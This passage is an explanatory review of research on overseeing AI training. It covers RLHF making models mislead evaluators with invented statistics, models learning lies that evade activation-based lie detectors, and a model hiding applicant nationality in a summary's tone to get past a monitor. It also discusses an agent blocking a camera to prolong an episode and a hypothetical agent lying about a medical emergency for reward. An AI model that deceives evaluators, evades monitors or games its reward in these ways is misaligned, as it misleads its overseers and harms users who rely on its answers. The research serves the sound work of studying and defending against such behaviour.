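Training maximises J_obs. If the resulting policy does truly worse work than the best available policy, it has a lower J but looks at least as good to the operator. It must therefore lead the operator to overestimate bad work more than the best policy does, or to underestimate good work less, or both. Lang and colleagues call the first behaviour deceptive and the second overjustifying, and prove a theorem about such policies for cases in which events fully determine what the operator sees.

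Suppose a careful installation is worth 8 but looks like 6, because the log omits some of the checks. If the agent spends part of its time printing a detailed record of every step, the work is worth 7 and looks like 7. If it skips the checks and suppresses the error messages, the work is worth 3 but looks like 8. Training favours suppressing the error messages. If the operator makes that impossible, training favours the detailed record, which is honest but wastes effort on appearances.

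The developers may be able to correct for this if they know what the operator believes. Suppose the operator gives 1 to a log that proves success and 0.8 to an inconclusive log, and believes that four out of five inconclusive logs come from successful installations. The developers can then infer that the operator values success at 1 and failure at 0, since 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. If they have a record of what happened on the machine, they can reward the agent for the actual result instead of for the log. If the operator had scored only inconclusive logs, the developers would have one equation with two unknowns and could not determine either value.

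In proof-of-concept experiments, Lang and colleagues found that modelling what the human evaluator could observe can improve performance, though they acknowledge major conceptual difficulties. One is finding out what the evaluator believes. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Leon Lang and Patrick Forré analyse when a model of those beliefs is enough to recover the evaluator's values, and they propose using large pretrained models to build it. Such a method can reveal what the evaluator wants, but it can't supply a missing fact. If nobody has tested a drug, knowing exactly what the evaluator believes about it will not show whether it works.

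### Persuasion

Persuasion is harder to isolate as a cause of error, because sound arguments persuade people too. The best measurements of how persuasive current AI systems are come from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They ran four experiments, in which persuaders held 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, each person rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and people weren't told whether the persuader was an AI or a human.

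The AI systems changed people's ratings more than any group of human persuaders did. They beat randomly chosen online workers by 8.2 points, the best performers from a persuasion tournament by 5.6, and professional canvassers by 5.9. They also beat elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6 points, although the debaters had chosen the topics and prepared in advance. After about eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, the debaters were still 4.1 points behind. In the fourth experiment, an AI raised more money for a charity than professional fundraisers.

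The AI's advantage seems to have come mostly from the amount of information it supplied. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limits also reduced checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. BoMAI's cap on the length of the agent's text would therefore remove some of this advantage, but the AI in the study was still as persuasive as coached elite debaters under similar limits.

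None of this shows that an AI can make people accept a false answer to a question that has a true one. The proposals were matters of opinion, and a participant who changed their mind after hearing good arguments may have been right to do so. Nobody paid the participants to reach correct verdicts. The researchers instructed existing models to persuade but didn't train them on the participants' reactions.

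The fact-checking of the conversations is more relevant to an operator. An automated system extracted the persuaders' claims and checked them against the web. The share of inaccurate claims correlated at only 0.05 with participants' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up". Accurate and inaccurate claims also had about the same association with how far people changed their minds. The researchers didn't assign false claims at random, so these are only correlations, but they suggest that readers who don't stop to check barely penalize falsehoods.

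The effects faded greatly with time. Among people who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The follow-up result is little help to an operator who has to enter a reward on the day of the conversation.

### Training on human approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on human approval makes a model more convincing without making it more accurate. It used two tasks with known answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. The models were small, with seven billion parameters, and are now well out of date.

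For the questions, Wen and colleagues tried two proxy rewards. One came from a model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from a model trained on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For the programs, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two simplest tests for that problem. This imitated the evaluators, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

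The evaluators in the main study were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. They judged each model's answers to 250 questions or problems from before and after training, without knowing which version had produced an answer. The false-positive rate in the table is the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted, counting only questions that both versions got wrong.

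| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from similar judgements | 6.0 points | 42.9% before, 58.5% after | 41.0% before, 65.1% after |
| Questions, reward from general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% before, 48.2% after | 46.7% before, 70.2% after |
| Programs, reward from two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% before, 45.7% after | 29.6% before, 47.9% after |

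Correctness barely rose in any of the three cases. In the first, the evaluators judged the trained model's answers less accurately than a coin toss would have. They were no less careful, since they used the full three minutes on questions both before and after training and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model. An operator therefore can't rely on evaluators' accuracy measured before training.

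The evaluators' comments indicate that before training, the question-answering model sometimes argued for one option and then chose the other, while the trained model was more consistent and better at inventing evidence. In one case, the trained model backed a wrong answer with made-up statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. The trained programming model wrote more tangled code, so evaluators relied on tests instead of reading it. One of its programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the full set. The untrained model's program had passed 58.3 per cent of the full set.

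Wen and colleagues also trained models on the correct answers. Correctness improved, and the false-positive rate rose much less. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the effect.

The flaw may have come from the training setup rather than from people, however. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found in the code that the reward models for the questions scored arguments without being given the passage. The model in training was given only the first 482 tokens, or word pieces, of passages that averaged about 5,000. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened passages, it judged that 86 to 88 per cent of the shortened ones didn't contain enough information to answer the question. This left the model in training almost no way to increase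 its reward except by making better arguments.

Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward and at first got a similar result. The proxy reward rose while accuracy fell, and the trained model gave the same letter about 98 per cent of the time. They put accuracy in the original experiment at about 52 per cent before training and 50 per cent after, which is no better than guessing. They then used a newer model, Llama 3.1, had it reason before answering, and gave both it and the reward model enough of the passage. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent.

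Chandna and colleagues attribute the original decline entirely to the missing text, but another of their runs counts against this. When they went back to the shortened passages and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the proxy reward rose. The missing text explains why the model couldn't learn to answer correctly, but it doesn't fully explain why accuracy fell in the original setup. The critics did not test their other changes separately.

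Jiaxin Wen told the paper's critics that human judges in earlier research had not had the whole story either. The critics replied that those judges had other aids, and that the paper never mentioned the omission. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* reports that Wen also cited two papers to defend the setup's realism, but the commenter did not find them convincing.

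The criticism weakens the claim that ordinary training has so large an effect. It does not overturn the human results, because the evaluators had the passage in front of them and still accepted more wrong answers from the trained models. Chandna and colleagues ran no study with people, so we don't know whether their repaired model's wrong answers were more convincing than before. They also reran only one of the three settings. For the programs, they found that the training setup cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but they did not repeat the training. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. Once the reward model in their repaired run could recognise true answers, training produced more of them, which is the other side of the selection argument.

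### Lie detectors

If the operator can't tell from the text that an answer is false, the model's internal state may still contain a sign that it is. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers called activations, and a simple classifier can learn to distinguish the activations that accompany true statements from those that accompany deceptive ones. Developers could use this classifier as a lie detector to correct the operator's verdicts before training on them.

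Cundy and Gleave (2025), at the research organisation FAR.AI, tested this in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. They made a dataset of about 65,000 situations, each with a truthful and a deceptive response. In one, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful response describes the incident and the deceptive one denies it.

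The researchers trained a detector on 5 per cent of the data and used it to help label the rest. A cheap evaluator judged the responses that the detector passed, and a more expensive, reliable evaluator judged those it flagged. Both evaluators were simulated. A truthful response scored 1, a lie the detector caught scored −1, and a lie it missed scored 2, because the researchers assumed that the cheap evaluator would prefer a good lie to the truth. When these scores were converted into preferences, a missed lie beat the truth 73 per cent of the time and a caught lie beat it 12 per cent of the time.

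The scoring has the same structure as the example of the 100 answers. If the detector catches a share t of lies, a lie chosen at random earns 2(1 − t) − t, or 2 − 3t, on average. At a detection rate of 90 per cent this is −0.7, compared with 1 for telling the truth. But a lie that the detector misses still earns 2. Cundy and Gleave acknowledge that undetected lying remains the best policy, so the method depends on training not finding that policy.

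Whether training taught the model to tell lies that the detector missed depended on three conditions, the first of which was the detection rate. The training used GRPO, a method in which the model tries several responses to each prompt and learns from their scores. When the detector caught 95 per cent of lies, the trained model lied 8 per cent of the time. When it caught 57 per cent, the model lied 93 per cent of the time. A random lie would score only about 0.3 on average at the lower detection rate, so lying at random would not have been worthwhile. The trained models instead told lies that the detector missed.

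Exploration also mattered. DPO, a training method, uses a fixed set of response pairs, so the model can't try new lies and have them scored. Models trained this way lied less than 25 per cent of the time at realistic detection rates. The third condition was the strength of a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. When the detector caught about 70 per cent of lies, a strong penalty kept a GRPO model honest. With a weak penalty, about 90 per cent of its responses were undetected lies, and at the weakest setting they all followed the same odd template.

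Larger models make detection easier but may also learn the evaluator's weaknesses faster, so it was unclear whether the method would still work on them. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) tested it on models with up to 405 billion parameters, with the same limit on how far each model could move from its starting point. At a detection rate of 99 per cent, undetected lies fell from 34 per cent of responses in the smallest Llama model (one billion parameters) to 14 per cent in the largest. The trend was much less reliable with weaker detectors.

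At detection rates of 80 per cent or less, the larger models' proxy rewards reflected the cheap evaluator's preference for undetected lies more strongly than the small models' did, so they do not explain this improvement. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that the larger models told fewer lies before reinforcement learning began, and that this made up for the worse incentive. The result therefore depends partly on starting with an honest model and not letting it change much.

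They also tested a cheaper version that gives every flagged response a score of −1, whether or not it is a lie, so the expensive evaluator isn't needed once the detector exists. At detection rates of 90 per cent or more, its rate of undetected lies was about 10 to 20 per cent, similar to the full method's.

The method becomes impractical when the detector is trained on different data from the responses it has to judge. Hollinsworth and colleagues report that, at a detection rate of 90 per cent, a detector trained on the same kind of data flagged 0.3 per cent of honest responses from Llama models and 1.9 per cent from Qwen models. Detectors trained on other datasets flagged between 3.7 and 14 per cent for Llama, and between 43 and 67 per cent for Qwen. In another test, a detector trained on text from other models flagged more than half of an eight-billion-parameter model's own honest responses.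 An expensive evaluator would then have to review most of the data, which the detector was supposed to make unnecessary.

Because the evaluators were simulated, these results are more favourable than a real project might expect. Every comparison paired one truthful response with one deceptive one, and the conversation always included the facts that exposed the lie, so a careful reader could have caught it without a detector. Developers would need the detector most when those facts are missing, but Hollinsworth and colleagues did not test such cases. They also did not test models that reason at length before answering.

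A lie detector also works only when the model knows that what it says is false. Wen and colleagues tried a similar technique that had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to sabotage code, but it did little better than chance on the models they had trained themselves. The detector may have transferred badly. Another possible reason is that a model that has seen only the first tenth of a passage often doesn't know the right answer, so its activations may contain no sign of lying when it argues for the wrong one.

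## Whether longer episodes help

The readers in Wen and colleagues' study had three minutes to judge an answer about a passage of several thousand words. A longer episode would give them more time to inspect the answer. Some of the answer's consequences might also appear before the operator has to finalize the reward.

These two benefits give the agent different incentives. If the operator takes the agent's finished answer away and studies it for a week, the agent can earn more reward only by writing an answer that holds up under that study. If the operator spends the week waiting to see what happens, the agent can also earn more reward by making the week's events look good.

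### More time to inspect an answer

An early experiment on AI assistance shows how much a time limit can lower accuracy. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) gave people five minutes per question to answer multiple-choice questions about short stories that take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Four participants working alone averaged 49 per cent correct, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Combining their answers in a weighted vote raised this only to 50 per cent. A team in an earlier study had reached about 94 per cent without a time limit.

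A chat assistant partly made up for the lack of time. It got at most 67 per cent right by itself, but participants who could question it averaged 77 per cent, and their combined vote reached 86 per cent. Many used it to find quotations, which they then looked up in the story. A fifth participant, whom the researchers left out of the results, scored 89 per cent alone in the same five minutes, apparently by reading exceptionally fast. All the evidence was in the story, so anyone who could read enough of it could answer.

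Bowman and colleagues also used exam questions on specialised subjects, with no text to consult. People alone scored 57 per cent, the model alone scored at most 66 per cent, and people with the model scored 75 per cent. Participants reported cross-examining the model, so they seemed to have learned to catch its mistakes.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) went back to the transcripts in *Confirmation Bias* and found a less encouraging explanation. On the exam questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. They did best on the questions where they sent none. Difficult questions probably led to longer conversations, so this doesn't show that questioning the model did harm. But the pattern fits a simple strategy of answering when you know the answer and otherwise trusting the model.

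That strategy can raise a person's score substantially. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 per cent of the questions and guesses among four options on the rest, scoring 55 per cent on average. A model gets 60 per cent right, both on the questions the person knows and on the rest. If the person copies the model whenever they don't know the answer, they score 40 + 0.6 × 60 = 76 per cent without noticing any of the model's mistakes. An operator who used this strategy on tasks entirely beyond their knowledge would accept everything the agent said.

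Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions that few participants could answer unaided. In the preliminary experiment, 192 people could question GPT-3.5 about two-choice problems. The model alone was right 75 per cent of the time, but the people who consulted it were right only 69 per cent. Others, who also saw the model's arguments for both options, were right 73 per cent of the time.

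People had much longer in the main experiment. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom each answered 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an artificial language. For each question, they estimated how likely each option was, read GPT-4's answer and revised their estimate. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without AI, and gave a final estimate. They knew the model was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". Half also received research suggestions written by the model.

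Participants who didn't see the suggestions chose the right option 74 per cent of the time, and those who did chose it 73 per cent of the time. GPT-4 had been right on 75 per cent of the questions. After about 16 hours of research each, participants therefore scored no better than if they had immediately accepted every answer GPT-4 gave.

Participants' research also made them more confident in the model's wrong answers. Many took finding nothing against an answer as evidence for it. One concluded that the AI must be correct because nothing they had found specifically disputed it. The suggestions didn't help much with this. Experts who reviewed the suggestions that accompanied wrong answers thought only 39 per cent were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

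If the operator's final confidence had been the reward, the research would have raised the reward for wrong answers. But training responds to differences between rewards, and participants' confidence rose more when the model was right. So the extra time may have improved the reward slightly, even though it didn't improve the verdicts.

Recchia and colleagues did not compare different amounts of research time, so we don't know what two hours per question would have achieved. They also caution that the bias may be weaker in expert judges or with better methods of oversight. Unlike a surgeon who spends 20 minutes on a surgical question, most of these participants did not know what evidence would count against the answer, and more time helps an operator much less without that knowledge.

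### What slow judgements cost

If a developer can pay for 10,000 hours of evaluators' time, the evaluators can make 60,000 judgements that take ten minutes each or 250 that take forty hours each.

Suppose also that one answer in a thousand contains a falsehood that takes forty hours to expose. About 60 of the 60,000 answers will contain one, and the evaluators will reward all 60. With the slow judgements, the evaluators would catch any such falsehood, but there is only a 22 per cent chance that any of the 250 answers contains one. The agent would also get little practice at anything else, and a proxy reward trained on 250 verdicts would have to extrapolate in almost every case.

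The developer could instead judge every answer quickly and pick some at random for a full audit. In the earlier example, the operator accepts true answers 90 per cent of the time and one well-argued falsehood every time. If audits always reach the right verdict and the agent can't tell which answers the developer will audit, then auditing a share q of all answers gives true answers an average reward of 0.9 + 0.1q and the falsehood an average of 1 − q. True answers earn more once q exceeds one in eleven.

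Auditing one answer in ten takes an average of four hours and ten minutes per answer, so the budget covers 2,400 answers, 240 of them audited. The true answer then earns a reward of 0.91 and the false one 0.90. The margin is narrow, but this approach takes just over a tenth of the time per answer that auditing everything would. It still works only for tasks that someone can settle by inspection in forty hours, which rules out the proposed drug.

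### Letting consequences count

An operator can sometimes judge an action by its consequences when they can't judge it by inspection. Suppose an agent emails a supplier to negotiate a price. The operator may not know whether the email is good, but they can wait to reward the agent until the supplier agrees to a discount. Ordinary reinforcement learning then credits the email for the later reward. The operator only has to recognise a good price, and the agent can discover ways of negotiating that the operator would never have thought of.

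An agent negotiating a price may invent a lower offer from a competitor. If the operator looks only at the final price, the operator ends up rewarding the lie. Once later events also count towards the reward, the agent has a reason to steer them towards whatever the operator will reward, including by influencing the evidence the operator sees.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) state this as a theorem in *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper. In their terms, an agent has a control incentive over a quantity if it could get more reward by setting that quantity directly. At any step, an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent has a control incentive over every remaining state and reward in the episode. Lengthening the episode adds more states and rewards that the agent has an incentive to control.

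An agent could influence the operator's opinions. In his discussion with Cohen, Dai thought that if the episode allowed enough exchanges and long enough answers, the best policy was more than 90 per cent likely to be something like hypnosis, or talking the operator into a world view that made them generous with rewards. This was only his guess, but it is a reason to distinguish an operator who spends longer reading from one who spends longer talking to the agent.

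The agent may also gain by keeping the episode going. Farquhar and colleagues demonstrate this in a small simulated world with two blocks, a hole and a camera. The agent earns 1 for each block it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 at every step. The designers want it to push in one block, at which point the camera sees the block and ends the episode. An agent trained to look far enough ahead learned to put a block in front of the camera, so the episode continued and the agent pushed in both blocks. Pushing in the second block increases the total reward if it takes no more than 99 extra steps. An agent trained to consider only its next reward did not learn to block the camera.

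BoMAI's operator is in a sealed room, so a longer episode gives the operator no new information from outside. The agent can still gain by prolonging the episode, as Dai's medical example shows.

### The emergency question

Suppose an operator in BoMAI's room describes some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment, which they do. If the agent says so, the operator leaves for hospital and the agent loses the rest of the episode's rewards.

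Suppose the episode has 100 steps, the question comes at step 20, and the operator usually gives 0.8 per step. If the agent answers truthfully, the operator gives it 1 and leaves, so the agent earns a total of 1 from that point on. If it says no and the operator believes it, it earns 0.8 for that step and each of the 80 that follow, or 64.8 in total. Even if the operator has only a 2 per cent chance of believing the lie, and the agent gets nothing otherwise, lying has an expected value of about 1.3.

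Lengthening the episode makes this worse. With 1,000 steps, a successful lie at step 20 earns 784.8 and the truth still earns 1.

Giving a single reward at the end doesn't fix the problem if the operator can enter it only at step 100. If the operator leaves at step 20, the agent gets no reward. The true answer now earns 0 and the lie earns perhaps 0.8.

A single reward works better if the operator can end the episode at any time and enter one reward for the whole episode before the door opens. The true answer then earns 1 at step 20, a lie earns 0.8 at step 100, and the agent loses no reward by sending the operator to hospital. Events outside still can't affect the reward. The agent no longer earns more just by prolonging the episode, although it still benefits from extra time if more conversation would raise the reward.

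The operator still has to enter the mark before seeing a doctor, when they don't yet know the right answer. Suppose that one case in twenty is an emergency, and that a cautious operator gives 1 for every "yes" and 0.8 for every "no". An agent that always answers truthfully earns 0.81 on average, while one that always says "yes" earns 1, so training would produce an agent that tells everyone to go to hospital.

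Putting each question in its own episode would remove the penalty for leaving just as well, because the agent would have no later rewards to lose. So the remedy for the emergency question is a shorter episode, or at least a reward that doesn't depend on the episode's length, though neither would help the operator tell whether the answer was right.

### Rewarding a forecast instead of waiting

An operator can reward an action immediately, based on their estimate of how much good it will do later. This kind of reward is called approval, and Christiano proposed training agents on it in 2014.

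Farquhar and colleagues' method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), combines approval with a very short horizon. At step i, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action that maximises

rᵢ + E[rᵢ₊₁ + … + r_T],

the immediate reward plus the expected rewards up to the last step, T. MONA favours the action that maximises

rᵢ + Aᵢ,

where Aᵢ is the operator's forecast of how much the action improves the prospects for the task. Later rewards have no effect on the training of the current action. The agent's horizon is therefore a single step, compared with a whole episode for BoMAI.

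A MONA agent can still learn to carry out long plans if the operator can see the point of each step. It gains nothing by setting up a trick for later unless the setup itself looks good to the operator. For instance, blocking the camera doesn't appear to help get a block into a hole, so the operator would see no reason to reward it, even without realising that it is a trick.

Farquhar and colleagues also tested MONA on two language tasks, using Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. Each task had two steps. MONA used the same rewards as ordinary training and differed only in that the reward for the second step could not influence what the model learned to do in the first.

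In one task, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. A second model graded the tests for correctness but had no instructions to check that they covered the whole problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests. For example, it might test only whether a program for counting items returns zero for an empty list, and then write one that always returns zero. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA model earned less measured reward, but its programs did better on the good tests.

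Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, asked David Lindner, one of MONA's inventors, why the MONA model didn't write trivial tests too. If the grader rewarded only correctness, trivial tests would earn as much as thorough ones. Lindner thought the grader had probably scored thorough tests slightly higher despite its instructions, as a human might. He and his colleagues had not run the experiment with a reward for correctness alone. MONA removes the extra reward for preparing a trick, so even a slightly higher score for good work can determine what the model learns. If good work earns no more than other work, the outcome depends on the model's existing habits.

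In the other task, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then used only the summary to decide whether to approve the loan. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

Ordinary training produced a model that avoided the penalties and still scored higher than it could have without knowing the applicant's nationality. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, describing a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances doubtfully. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, the model's performance fell sharply. The MONA model scored about as well as a model can without using nationality, and the same change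 did not affect its performance.

The researchers suspect that the model was already inclined not to mention nationality before training began, so the monitor may not have taught it to hide what it was doing. In one run, they accidentally reversed the penalty and rewarded mentions of nationality, but the ordinary model still concealed it.

The benefit disappeared when approval depended on outcomes. In a further test, instead of using a forecast, the researchers gave each summary to a fixed copy of the model, let it make the loan decision, and used that decision's score as approval for the summary. Although training still considered only one step, the model learned to signal nationality to the fixed copy. An operator who watches what happens before giving approval can therefore bring back the incentive that MONA was supposed to remove.

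The camera world also gives a rough idea of how a longer horizon helps. Farquhar and colleagues added random error to the approval and varied the number of steps that training considered. When the errors were large, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task at all. Longer horizons also made it more likely to block the camera. Even with large errors, the agent did the task properly at some intermediate horizon, but the researchers could find that horizon only because they already knew that the agent could cheat by blocking the camera.

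MONA doesn't prevent tricks that fit into one step. In the programming task, the model could still write a program that recognised each test and printed the expected result. A convincing false answer to a single question is also a single step, so MONA doesn't solve the central problem of human reward. Farquhar and colleagues expect single-step tricks to be easier to detect, and recommend making steps small enough for the operator to evaluate accurately. They don't recommend MONA for today's systems, where they think better monitoring is enough.

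### Simulated hindsight

An approving operator can also make a bad forecast because the agent has misled them. A customer who has just been falsely told that a television has every feature they want will predict that they'll enjoy owning it. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes leaving the forecast to a simulator that doesn't know what the agent said.

In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a customer talks to a shopping assistant and decides what to buy. A language model then simulates the result of the purchase, and the evaluator sees this result before rating the assistant. The simulator isn't given the conversation, so the assistant can't make its predictions more optimistic by exaggerating, though they may still be wrong.

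Liang and colleagues trained assistants with simulated customers and evaluators. Each customer wanted a particular feature, such as 8K resolution, but couldn't see which of three products had it. Buying a suitable product scored between 0 and 1 depending on its price, with 1 for the cheapest. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. When evaluators rated one assistant immediately after the conversation, its ratings rose throughout training while its customers' purchase scores fell below zero. In one example, it claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. An assistant trained with simulated hindsight told the customer that none of the televisions had it.

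The researchers then tried both kinds of assistant on 200 people, who rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met their requirements.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the result (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
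| Regret, based on whether buyers returned the item | 64% | 23% |

An operator scoring the assistants at the end of the conversation would have judged them about equally good, but their scores differed by more than a point once the result was known. For this kind of task, simulated hindsight gives much of the benefit of a longer episode without exposing anyone to the consequences of bad advice.

The method works this well partly because the outcomes are easy to simulate. The researchers had written a table that listed whether a television had 8K resolution, but nobody has such a table for an untested drug. Hiding the conversation from the simulator also doesn't remove the simulator's own systematic errors. If it consistently overrates one brand, the assistant can get more reward by recommending that brand, without saying anything false. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation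 may not capture long and complicated chains of events.

Farquhar and colleagues regard feedback based on outcomes, including simulated ones, as a step back towards ordinary reinforcement learning. They would rather have the operator judge actions by foresight and use other methods against single-step tricks such as flattery. Simulated hindsight helps against advice that sounds better than it is, while MONA helps against actions that set up a later trick. Simulated hindsight could reward those actions if the simulator accurately predicted their results.

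### Who has to make the forecast

To approve an action, the operator has to work out where it will lead, which is often what they wanted the agent to do for them. If they can't see why an action is good, the agent won't learn to take it. Farquhar and colleagues accept this limitation. Their example is move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which baffled experts but turned out to be brilliant. They think an agent trained with MONA would have had great difficulty learning it.

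Somebody has to forecast whether a research programme will be worthwhile, because an operator can't wait decades to find out. If the forecast comes from training on eventual rewards, it predicts what will earn reward, and the operator has no assurance that this is what they want.

The operator also needs less foresight to judge a plan than to invent it. Lindner told Filan that he often recognises that a student's research proposal is excellent even though he would not have thought of it himself. Filan made a similar point about move 37. Commentators found it unusual but took it seriously, and Lee thought about it for a long time. A panel of strong players with time to analyse the move might have approved it.

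An operator can get help from better forecasters, such as a research team or a prediction market, where people bet on what will happen. This can go wrong if the forecasters notice something the operator misses. In the loan task, traders might notice the signal hidden in a summary and correctly predict a high score. The operator would see only the high prediction and reward the summary for it.

One person's forecast can fail in the same way. Filan described an example from a 2020 post by the researcher Richard Ngo, in which an AI writes the first paragraph of a book. The reader imagines the finished book, predicts that they will like it, and approves the paragraph, without realising that they will like it because it is effective propaganda. Lindner agreed that such a policy could earn the most approval, but he doubted that training would find it, because the operator would have to foresee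 the good result while missing the bad way it came about.

If the agent proposed a cancer drug, MONA would give it no reason to tamper with a trial next month, since the trial's result would not affect its reward. For the same reason, the agent would keep the approval it received for a convincing proposal even if the drug was useless.

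## Whether several evaluators help

Dai also suggested extending what an operator can evaluate by putting several people in the room. They could all judge the same answer and vote, each could check a different part of it, or one could watch another for signs of manipulation.

### The jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, showed that a group can judge better than its members do. Suppose five evaluators decide whether an answer is true. Each is right 70 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, so one person's mistake makes nobody else's more likely. The majority is right if at least three of them are, which has a probability of

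10(0.7)³(0.3)² + 5(0.7)⁴(0.3) + (0.7)⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837.

The terms give the chances of exactly three, four and five correct votes. With fifteen evaluators, the majority is right 95 per cent of the time, and this approaches 100 per cent as the panel grows.

The theorem works in reverse when each evaluator is right less than half the time. On answers chosen to mislead, each might be right only 40 per cent of the time. The majority verdict of five evaluators is then right 31.7 per cent of the time, and that of fifteen 21.3 per cent. Both results can describe the same panel, because the 70 per cent accuracy is an average over ordinary answers, while training selects for misleading ones.

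Training depends on which answer earns more reward. Suppose each evaluator accepts a true answer with probability 0.9 and a particular falsehood with probability 0.95. A majority of five accepts the true answer with probability 0.991 and the falsehood with probability 0.999, so the falsehood still earns more reward. Adding more such evaluators never reverses this order, because the majority is more likely to accept whichever answer each evaluator is more likely to accept. The vote can change which answer earns more only if the evaluators differ in what fools them.

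### Rules for combining scores

In an earlier example, an operator accepted true answers 90 per cent of the time and one well-argued falsehood every time. Suppose there are now five evaluators, who all accept true answers 90 per cent of the time. Some of them always accept the falsehood, and the rest accept it 10 per cent of the time. The table shows the average reward under three rules.

| Rule | True answer | Falsehood that fools one | Fools three | Fools four | Fools all five |
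|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the five scores | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 1 |
| 1 if a majority accepts | 0.99 | 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 only if all accept | 0.59 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 1 |

The majority rule works very well when a falsehood fools one evaluator, but it doesn't help when three are fooled. Averaging still rewards the truth slightly more than the falsehood when four are fooled. Requiring unanimity rewards the truth much more in that case, but it rejects 41 per cent of true answers. Using the lowest of the five scores as the reward is the same as requiring unanimity when every score is 0 or 1. With finer scores, the most doubtful evaluator sets the reward.

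A falsehood that fools all five evaluators earns the maximum reward however the developer combines their scores. The same would be true with fifty evaluators who shared the blind spot.

Strict rules reject many correct answers when evaluators often fail to confirm things that are true. *HALLMARK* (2026), a study of tools that detect false citations, compares two rules for combining searches of three databases. Rejecting a citation if any database had no match excluded 73 per cent of the genuine ones. Rejecting it only if all three had no match reduced this to 5 per cent, but let through more citations with corrupted details. Also checking for database records that contradicted the citation caught most of these. A panel of people could use a similar rule that lets an evaluator veto an answer by identifying a specific error, but not merely by doubting it.

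According to *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), a model trained on verdicts from a language-model judge can also learn to refuse questions it could have answered correctly, because the judge doubted answers of that kind. Adding more judges doesn't fix this if they share the doubt.

### How often evaluators make the same mistakes

Statisticians describe the loss of independence with an effective number of evaluators. If n evaluators have an average correlation ρ between their errors, the effective number is

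n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With ρ at 0, nine evaluators count as nine. With ρ at 1, they always err together and count as one.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how correlated the errors of nine language models from seven families were. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, every model judged whether one sentence implied the other, contradicted it or did neither. The answer key was the majority opinion of 100 human annotators. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6.

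The panel's majority was right 72 per cent of the time, whereas independent judges with the same individual error rates would be expected to reach about 94 per cent. The best single judge scored 71.8 per cent. On another dataset, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 points, but an operator would need the right answers to know which judge was best. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time. Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, but the effective number of judges was still only 2.7 on pairs where at least 80 per cent of the annotators agreed.

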